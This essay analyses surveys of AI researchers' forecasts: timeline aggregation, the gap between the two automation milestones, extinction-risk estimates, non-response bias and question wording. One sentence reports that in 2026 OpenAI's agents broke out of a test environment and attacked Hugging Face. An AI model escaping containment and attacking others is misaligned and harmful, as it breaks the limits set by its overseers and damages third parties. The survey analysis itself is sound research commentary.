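Here $t$ is the number of years from now. The curve reaches 10% after 4.6 years, 50% after 30 and 90% after just under 100. It also gives probabilities for years this person was not asked about, such as 37% within 20 years, so her answers can be combined with those of someone who got the other form of the question.

The last step is to average the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the $i$th person's probability that HLMI will exist within $t$ years, and there are $n$ people, the group's curve is

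$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the headline date is the year in which $\bar{F}(t)$ reaches 50%.

For example, suppose three people answer at the end of 2024, and their curves give probabilities of 80%, 35% and 5% for HLMI by the end of 2040. The mean is 40% and the median is 35%, so by either measure the group's even-chance date is after 2040. Finding that date requires the rest of the curves. If all three have the simple shape above, they reach 50% in 2031, 2050 and 2241 respectively, and the average of the curves reaches 50% in 2050.

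### How the choice of method moves the date

An analyst could summarise those three people's forecasts in other ways. Averaging their individual even-chance dates would give 2107, because the third person's date is so remote. Taking the median probability in each year would reproduce the second person's curve, which, like the average curve, reaches 50% in 2050. The median curve then reaches 90% around 2110, but the average curve doesn't reach 90% until about 2400, when the third person's probability reaches 70%.

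Averaging the curves therefore keeps a single extreme answer from shifting the headline date much, but a large group of sceptics can still make it later. Suppose 40% of respondents think that machines won't match human work for several centuries. The average across all respondents can't reach 50% until the other 60% give an average probability of 83%.

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Tom Adamczewski's report on this problem, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024). The same month, it released open-source code and new charts of the 2023 results in a post by Ben Weinstein-Raun. The anonymised answers are public too, so anyone can rerun the analysis with a different curve or average.

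The form of the question has a large effect on the forecast. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while the answers of those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. If AI Impacts had used only one form, its headline date would have been 2040 or 2057 instead of the published 2047, which combines both. Respondents given fixed years also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference isn't peculiar to the 2023 sample.

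It also isn't the reason the date fell so far between 2022 and 2023. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

The FAOL date depends more on the fitted curves than the HLMI date does. Fixed-years questions usually stop at 50 years, which in 2023 meant 2073, and the FAOL date came out 43 years after that. For anyone who gave less than a 50% chance by 2073, the 50% date has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Two people might both say 30% within 50 years, but one gives 7% within 10 years and 13% within 20, while the other gives 2% and 7%. Gamma curves fitted to these answers reach 50% after about 97 years for the first person and 76 for the second. A difference of a few percentage points in their guesses about the next two decades therefore moves the 50% date by about two decades.

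### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

In every round, the even-chance date for FAOL has come more than 50 years after the one for HLMI. By the definitions, it shouldn't come later at all, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL is even a little easier to satisfy, since it's enough that the machines *could* be built. Whenever HLMI exists, then, FAOL should exist too, and for any year $t$

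$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) \ge P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

Collectively, the respondents put these two milestones in the wrong order. In 2023 they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, but gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance only by 2037.

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI Impacts asks some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first question and 774 the second, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, the two groups should hold much the same views about the future. Something about the questions must be producing most of the gap.

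Grace and colleagues note that only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rules out a major disruption to science. Someone answering about full automation of labor (FAOL) can therefore allow for such a disruption and give later dates.

Rough arithmetic suggests that this can't account for much. The HLMI group's probability was 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047, so suppose it was about 30% for 2037, halfway between. The FAOL group gave 10% for that year. To bring 30% down to 10%, respondents would have to see a two-thirds chance of a disruption by 2037 that was serious enough to prevent full automation:

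$$0.30 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 0.10$$

It is hard to believe that many of them were so gloomy about the next fourteen years.

The questions also differ in what respondents have just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen, so they reach FAOL with a specific job in mind that they expect to be hard to automate. HLMI respondents don't do this exercise, and a busy person may read "every task" as nearly every task.

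*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about what share of paid human tasks machines would be able to do. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5%. The median forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Respondents therefore expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. If the HLMI group in ESPAI pictures machines doing something like 90% of tasks and the FAOL group pictures them taking over the very last occupation, we would expect the two groups' forecasts to be several decades apart.

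This seems the best available explanation, though it doesn't show which group gave the better answer. Thinking about hard cases may have made the FAOL respondents more careful, but it may also have focused them on one job and made them too pessimistic about the rest.

Grace and her co-authors also say that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. For example, the word "occupation" may bring employers, unions and licensing boards to mind. A respondent could believe that a machine will be able to do everything a nurse does by 2050 and still be unable to picture a hospital without nurses. The instruction to ignore adoption is easy to forget when the question is about jobs. According to Portfolio, the authors again say for the 2024 round that the cause is unclear and that differences in definition and wording may contribute.

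A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI estimate than to the FAOL one. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Someone who has worked for 10 years and thinks the field has covered 40% of the distance would need another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This somewhat supports the earlier date, because respondents didn't have to imagine a world of fully capable machines. But each answer covers only one research area, and machines couldn't do everything until the slowest area reached human level. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, even though 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

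The gap between researchers' answers to the two questions has narrowed since 2022 because both waits have shrunk by roughly the same proportion. In relative terms, the answers are no closer together. The wait for FAOL was 3.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times as long in 2023 and 4.1 times as long in 2024.

All this makes either date much less precise than a single year suggests. In 2023, the same population of researchers put the arrival of machines that can do all human work at 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on how the question was worded. The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents as the one before, so it measured average opinion more precisely, but Grace and colleagues note that the individual forecasts had not drawn closer together. In each of the first three rounds, people who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia also expected HLMI significantly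 sooner than those who had taken theirs in North America.

Changes between rounds are easier to trust than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same, because a constant bias in the questions would shift every round's dates equally. Small changes may still mean nothing. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved slightly earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, which a constant bias can't explain. In both rounds since 2022, the two dates moved earlier, by a total of 18 years for HLMI and 66 for FAOL.

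## Whether AI researchers expect good or bad outcomes

AI Impacts also asks its respondents what will happen to humanity once machines can do everything people can. In 2023, about two-thirds of them thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. In December 2024, about half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. These figures come from different questions and years, but they don't conflict. Many researchers gave answers in 2023 that reflected both views.

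### Five outcomes that share 100%

One ESPAI question has respondents assume that HLMI will arrive and divide a total probability of 100% among five descriptions of its overall long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The questionnaire gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median answers in 2016 were, in that order, 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80% because each is the median for one outcome taken separately. If three people were each certain of a different outcome, the median for every outcome would be zero.

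In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of this group, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

A hypothetical researcher might assign probabilities of 30%, 35%, 15%, 12% and 8% to the five outcomes, from best to worst. She gives 65% to the good outcomes and 20% to the bad ones, so she is a net optimist. She also thinks there is an 8% chance of something like extinction. Moving that 8% to "on balance bad" would not change the label, which depends only on whether the good or bad outcomes have the larger total. She can expect a good outcome and still take that 8% risk seriously, just as a patient who expects a heart operation to add years to her life may still make a will beforehand.

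About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) expected good outcomes on the whole but gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

An AI that could cure most diseases could probably also do enormous damage, so a researcher who expects HLMI to change everything has reason to put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A researcher who expects it to change little will put most of the probability on outcomes in between.

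AI Impacts slightly overstates the case when it concludes, in its summary of the 2023 results, that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. Among net optimists, 52% (about 35% of all respondents) gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Some of them may have said 4%, but many could fairly be called confident.

### The questions about extinction

Every respondent who completes the survey also gets one of three more direct questions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces the general version, in which respondents give the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version adds a 100-year limit. The third is about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

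None of the three questions is about extinction alone. A respondent could count it as disempowerment if people in 2150 lived comfortably but had permanently lost any say over the institutions that run their lives. Critics have objected to the survey's approach, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the survey may have leaned toward an alarmist view.

In 2023 the median answer was 5% for both the general question and the 100-year version, and 10% for the version about control. The median for an extremely bad outcome on the five-outcome question was also 5%. Grace argues from this agreement that the typical researcher's answer of at least 5% doesn't depend on one phrasing. She is right, but four similar questions put to the same pool of people can't show whether 5% is a good estimate.

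In the 2024 round, the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. The 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question had a mean of 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean on the same question rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. If 51 out of 100 people say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, even though the other 98 gave the same answer as before.

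The political commentator Richard Hanania gives quartiles for a December 2024 survey that appears to be the same one. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less, half said 10% or less, and three-quarters said 25% or less. The 10% and 25% figures match Portfolio's.

With the mean, the quartiles also give a rough picture of the most worried researchers. Average the four quarters of the sample and the result has to be 18.2%, so their four separate averages must add up to 72.8%. The least worried quarter averages somewhere between 0% and 1%, the next between 1% and 10%, and the next between 10% and 25%. Those three add up to between 11% and 36%, so the average for the most worried quarter is

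$$72.8\% - 36\% \approx 37\% \quad\text{at least, and}\quad 72.8\% - 11\% \approx 62\% \quad\text{at most.}$$

One researcher in four, in other words, gives disaster something like even odds, while another quarter considers it a remote possibility.

This spread makes Hanania sceptical of the experts. Outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, he writes, but these experts can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that people should respond to a 2% chance of extinction much as they would to a 17% chance, by trying to make it far smaller. The reader has a point, because few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. But the size of the risk matters when the response has drawbacks. If a long pause in AI development would delay cures for millions of patients, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% has a much better reason to accept the delay than someone who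 puts it at 1%.

Another reader noted that some low estimates may already account for government action. The general question doesn't tell respondents to assume that policy stays as it is, so a researcher might answer 2% because she expects strict regulation. Citing her 2% as evidence that regulation is unnecessary would be a mistake.

Interviews give some sense of what people mean by these figures, and show that someone can think an outcome unlikely but still find its probability intolerable. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, called that absurdly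 high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety researchers are overrepresented, so the interviews can't show how common such views are inside the companies.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how AI models answered the general question. Their answer of 10% matches the researchers' 2024 median, but the match isn't independent support. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk and what experts think of it.

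### Harms over the next thirty years

ESPAI also asks how much concern some more familiar harms deserve over the next thirty years, such as authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, or AI worsening economic inequality by benefiting some people far more than others. The 2023 round covered eleven of these harms, according to the TIME article *Katja Grace*. For each one, at least a third of respondents thought it warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

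Portfolio gives 2024 figures for seven harms:

| Harm | Share calling for substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their people | 69–72% |
| Economic inequality grows | 69–72% |
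| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The harms at the top of the table are already happening to some degree. Anybody can make deepfakes, so researchers can worry about them without predicting how AI will develop. The two harms at the bottom depend on AI systems becoming much more powerful and then going wrong, which many respondents doubt will happen or expect only after the thirty-year period.

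Respondents rated the seven harms separately rather than ranking them, so someone who marked all seven "extreme" would raise every row equally. The 43% figure is low only compared with 83%.

### Why a 10% risk can come low on a list of concerns

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked to answer in their own words, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio says this result doesn't refute ESPAI's, because the two surveys used different samples and methods.

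The two results would be compatible even if the 3% had been zero. A hundred researchers could all think that AI is 95% likely to flood the internet with false information and 10% likely to end in extinction or disempowerment. They might all honestly write "false information" when asked for their main concern, even though they would all put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10%.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 shows a similar contrast within a single group of people. Playtech reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, while 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. When asked whether an AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Many of those people must have said they expected a mild or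 good outcome. The question about long-run effects accepted only one answer, so it didn't record how likely they thought the other outcomes were.

It still seems odd for a researcher to put the chance of extinction at 10% and worry more about deepfakes. Ten percent of eight billion lives is 800 million, so anyone who ranked harms by multiplying their probability by their size would put extinction far ahead of false information. One possible explanation is that ESPAI's general question has no deadline, and a disaster in 2120 may not feel like a concern at all. Respondents may also take "main concern" to mean something they encounter at work or could do something about. Or the 10% may be a loose guess, given only to answer the question, that the respondent would not bet on.

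Much of the gap seems to come from the format of the question. On ESPAI's list of harms, researchers could mark as many concerns as they liked, and more than four in ten marked an AI catastrophe as deserving substantial or extreme concern. Only 3% named it when O'Donovan and colleagues asked for their main concern. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys, but the 3% doesn't measure how many researchers take the risk seriously.

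### Severe harm within five years

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, combined the two approaches by asking 272 experts to estimate the probability and severity of each of 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025.

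For each risk, the experts divided the probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which the world carries on as usual and one in which it takes pragmatic precautions. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

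With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They gave reckless competition between developers or states 16.6%. With precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

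"Catastrophic" is a much lower bar than extinction, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside ESPAI's, even though the experts reached 21.5% for a single risk in five years. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The scale puts $100 billion of damage at the same level as a million deaths, which in effect values a life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

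The 24 probabilities can't simply be combined, either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

or 85%. The risks are not independent, though, and their definitions overlap. An engineered virus that someone designed with AI could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. All that follows from the panel's figures is that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%.

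The order of the risks is easier to use. The Delphi panel rated dangerous capabilities as the most severe risk, a category that includes an AI's ability to cause mass harm through its own misaligned behaviour. AI with badly set goals was near the bottom of ESPAI's list of concerns. The difference may come partly from who took part, but we would also expect it if researchers think such harms are unlikely but very large. False information topped ESPAI's list and was also among the Delphi panel's five most severe risks, so familiarity alone doesn't explain its high ranking in ESPAI.

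### Experts compared with the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the American public. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed both groups in 2024 and published the results in 2025. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio.

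*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes the two samples as more than 1,000 authors of AI publications living in the United States and more than 5,000 members of Pew's standing panel. The experts were especially optimistic about medical care, education and the economy.

The 83% of Americans outside the 17% include people who foresaw a mixture of good and bad or weren't sure, as well as those who expected harm. The same is true of the 44% of experts who didn't expect a positive effect. Pew's 56% and ESPAI's 68% measure different things. Pew's question was about one country over two decades, while ESPAI's is about humanity in the long run and assumes HLMI. A researcher could expect AI to be good for the United States for twenty years and still worry about what comes later.

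Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better, or because they have more to gain from it. Loakman and Lin's own survey, conducted in 2025 and published in November 2026, gives some support to the second explanation. They compared 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. The groups differed significantly on every statement they rated. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train AI on public data without the consent of copyright holders, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since easy access to data can help practitioners' careers while many other workers fear that AI will replace them.

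Practitioners also have more experience with AI. Most used chatbots and coding models for work, while fewer than 30% of the public used any AI for work or study. Practitioners may therefore be more likely to have seen its benefits firsthand.

The survey is small, and the researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people trade survey responses. So it can't settle how much of the experts' optimism comes from self-interest. But self-interest would be a strange explanation for AI researchers' worries. People whose careers depend on AI have little to gain from saying in a survey that it has a 10% chance of ending in human extinction or disempowerment.

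### Faster or slower progress

Researchers who see a serious risk don't necessarily want AI development to slow down. AI Impacts asks survey respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also found disagreement about the best pace.

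Some respondents who gave disaster at least a 10% chance must have preferred the current pace or a faster one, because 51% gave such a chance and only 34% wanted to slow down. They may think that the benefits justify the risk or that a slowdown would fail, or they may fear that only careful companies would slow down.

Respondents agree much more on the need for AI safety research. In 2024, 72% wanted more or much more of it. It is easier to support because a researcher can favour it whether she puts the chance of disaster at 1% or 50%, and whether she wants AI to arrive sooner or later. Most respondents would also give up nothing for it, and some might receive funding.

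These answers came well before the events of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of development. The Cybernews poll was taken afterwards, but it can't show whether those events changed researchers' minds. Nearly 40% of its respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, compared with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in ESPAI's 2024 round. However, Cybernews asked a different question, and even a random sample of its size, 103 people, would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points.

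## Who answers the surveys and how the risk questions are put

In December 2024 the median ESPAI respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. To conclude from this that AI researchers think the risk is 10%, we have to assume that AI Impacts invited the right people, that those who replied resemble those who didn't, that the questions didn't lead respondents to their answers, and that respondents believe the numbers they gave. The last assumption looks the weakest.

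### Who gets an invitation

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people who had published the year before at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It dropped 472 of these, nearly a quarter, because it had invited those people by mistake, and analysed the other 1,580. If mistakes were equally common among people who didn't reply, about 15,300 invitations went to the right people, and about 10% of those people replied.

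This rule counts a doctoral student with one paper as an AI researcher but excludes an engineer who trains OpenAI's largest models and publishes nothing. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less at the six venues than they used to.

It's unclear whether that raises or lowers the numbers. Someone who finds the risk intolerable may refuse a job at such a company, or may quit, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon also wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately".

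Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 survey's list of venues left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish there might well worry more about discrimination than about extinction. AI Impacts found that adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the results, but all four publish mostly technical work, so we can't infer much about how ethicists would answer.

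### What the other 90% might have said

If the 2024 respondents were a random sample of the people invited, the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more would have a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points. But they chose to reply. Let $r$ be the response rate, $s$ the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and $m$ the share of non-respondents who would have done so. The share among everyone invited is

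$$T = rs + (1-r)m$$

With $r = 0.10$ and $s = 0.51$, this comes to $0.051 + 0.9m$. Nobody knows $m$, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% (if $m = 0$) to about 95% (if $m = 1$).

A bigger survey wouldn't help, because at the 2024 round's 10% response rate the bounds are the same for 1,500 replies as for 150,000. AI Impacts calls that round the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, which is odd because its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The bounds are even wider for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Grace gives its response rate as 4%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

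Nobody should believe the ends of these ranges. To get down to 5%, every worried researcher would have to have replied, and every single non-respondent would have to be unworried. It is more useful to ask how much keener to reply the worried ones would have to be. If people who would give at least 10% are $k$ times as likely to reply as people who would give less, the true share is

$$T = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

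| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 61% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Nine times as likely | 10% |

So worried researchers could be rare only if they were vastly more likely to reply than their colleagues. But if they are just 5% more likely to reply, their true share falls below half and the median researcher gives less than 10%, which changes the headline result.

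In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which reports the 2023 results, a commenter called lilly argued that people who answered the survey could differ greatly from those who didn't. Many AI researchers don't seem too concerned about the risks, lilly wrote, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently. Another participant replied that response rates differed by at most about 1.5 to 1 between known groups, such as academics and industry researchers. This participant added that people couldn't tell from the invitation that their opinions about risk were relevant, and would be surprised if those opinions produced a ratio of even 2 to 1.

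### AI Impacts' checks on who replies

That reply assumes that people don't know what the survey is about. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders, to give people reasons to answer other than interest in the subject.

Some people look at the questions and leave. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace estimates that around 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who left would have put it below 10%,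 including them would lower that range moderately, to between 32% and 43%.

Most non-respondents, about 82% of everyone invited in 2023, never saw a question. A few may have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for warning about extinction. The response rates hardly differed, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2023, 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey.

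AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women made up only about a tenth of invitees. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. They gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more worrying. A participant in the same forum discussion thought reweighting the answers would probably have only small effects, apart from widening the spread.

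The best check uses how much respondents had already thought about the subject. In 2023 only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which roughly caps the share who came from the AI safety community. When Grace looked only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", their median was 5%, the same as for everyone. If committed worriers had been pulling the median up, removing them should have lowered it.

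This deals well with the concern that too many of the people who replied were worried about AI. It does less to rule out that too few were dismissive of the subject. A researcher who thinks all predictions about AI are silly might delete an email about the future of AI progress, and so be missing even from the group who had thought little about the subject. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could say why, and twelve used it. Two of them said they wanted to avoid helping campaigns to slow AI down or drawing attention away from present-day problems. Some people do therefore decline because of their views on AI, though twelve answers from tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common this is.

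On balance, a ratio somewhat above one seems quite likely, and a ratio much above two seems hard to believe. The true share giving at least 10% would then be between a third and a half.

The rise between the last two rounds is also hard to interpret because the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Per hundred invitations, AI Impacts got about six to eight answers of at least 10% in 2023 and five in 2024. Answers below 10% fell faster, from between seven and nine to five. Researchers may have become more worried over those fourteen months, or the unworried ones may have got tired of being asked. Grace's detailed checks mostly cover the 2023 round, so they can't show which explanation is right.

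### Whether the questions lead

Dietterich also objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He pointed out that some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions invite baseless speculation because they leave out how AI would cause extinction.

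Other critics pointed to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are connected with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to get, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias. That seems right, but it doesn't address the more likely influence, which is that people who already think about extinction decided what to ask. Choosing a topic doesn't necessarily lead people to an answer, though, and we can check whether the wording of the questions did so by comparing answers to different versions.

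The assumption about machine intelligence matters little, since the 2023 medians were nearly all 5% with or without it. The order of the questions also gives some protection against priming. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction even as an example, and asked everyone the direct question about extinction at the end.

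Van Erven's complaint about mechanisms is more interesting, because the direct question about people's inability to control AI does name one. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster in general:

$$P(\text{disaster through loss of control}) \le P(\text{disaster from AI})$$

Yet adding a mechanism to the question, as van Erven seems to want, gave a higher number in 2023. The median answer about loss of control was 10%, twice the median for the general question. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have agreed. Presumably a named cause makes the disaster easier to picture.

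Another question format changed answers by far more than a factor of two. Grace discusses an experiment, reported by Karger and co-authors in 2023, in which some people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

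Grace replies that someone who really believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, so it's hard to see why they would type 5. She adds that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and they can't all have meant something minuscule. To her knowledge, nobody has observed the effect more than once.

These are good arguments against the idea that respondents privately hold tiny probabilities and misreport them, but weaker ones against the idea that many have no definite probability until they see the answer box. Neither format is neutral, since a percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 100 and a comparison with a lightning strike suggests odds of one in hundreds of thousands. It isn't obvious which format gets closer to what people think.

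### How much thought goes into a number

Respondents have about 15 minutes to estimate when AI will be able to do each of four tasks, answer several other groups of questions, and finally give a probability of human extinction. They can hardly spend more than a minute or two on that last question, and nobody asks them to justify their answer. Dietterich must be right to doubt that most of them are doing a careful risk analysis.

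More time to think might not help respondents very much. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has thought about this risk for years. He told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same answer, which IBTimes Australia quotes, he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it." Ten percent is a natural choice for something that seems unlikely but too likely to ignore, and a respondent who picks it may have no reason to prefer it to 6% or 15%.

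Grace reports that respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. This is mild evidence that the answers aren't merely products of haste, though people who find the risk alarming are also more likely to keep thinking about it. Answers to the general question also differ widely. In 2023 the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, so most of those researchers must be badly wrong, as Grace concedes.

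She thinks the questions are worth asking because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers disprove this. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. Her argument holds even if every doubt about non-response is justified, because in 2024 about 760 people who had published at leading venues gave a probability of at least 10%.

### Audiences that chose themselves

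Other surveys show the effect of much stronger selection. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that about 180 people came and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Before the talk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was around 50%.

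Kestin and Soares took the question from ESPAI but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges instead of a blank box. The middle range was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". Someone with no idea what to say could easily have picked it.

Another of their questions is easier to compare with other polls, because several pollsters have used exactly the same words. It asks whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of this audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but people who dismiss the risk also don't usually attend an evening talk about it.

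After the talk, discussion and questions, which took about an hour, the median estimate was in the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Participants answered anonymously, but some may still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A newcomer whose estimate moves to a different range within an hour did not hold the original one very firmly.

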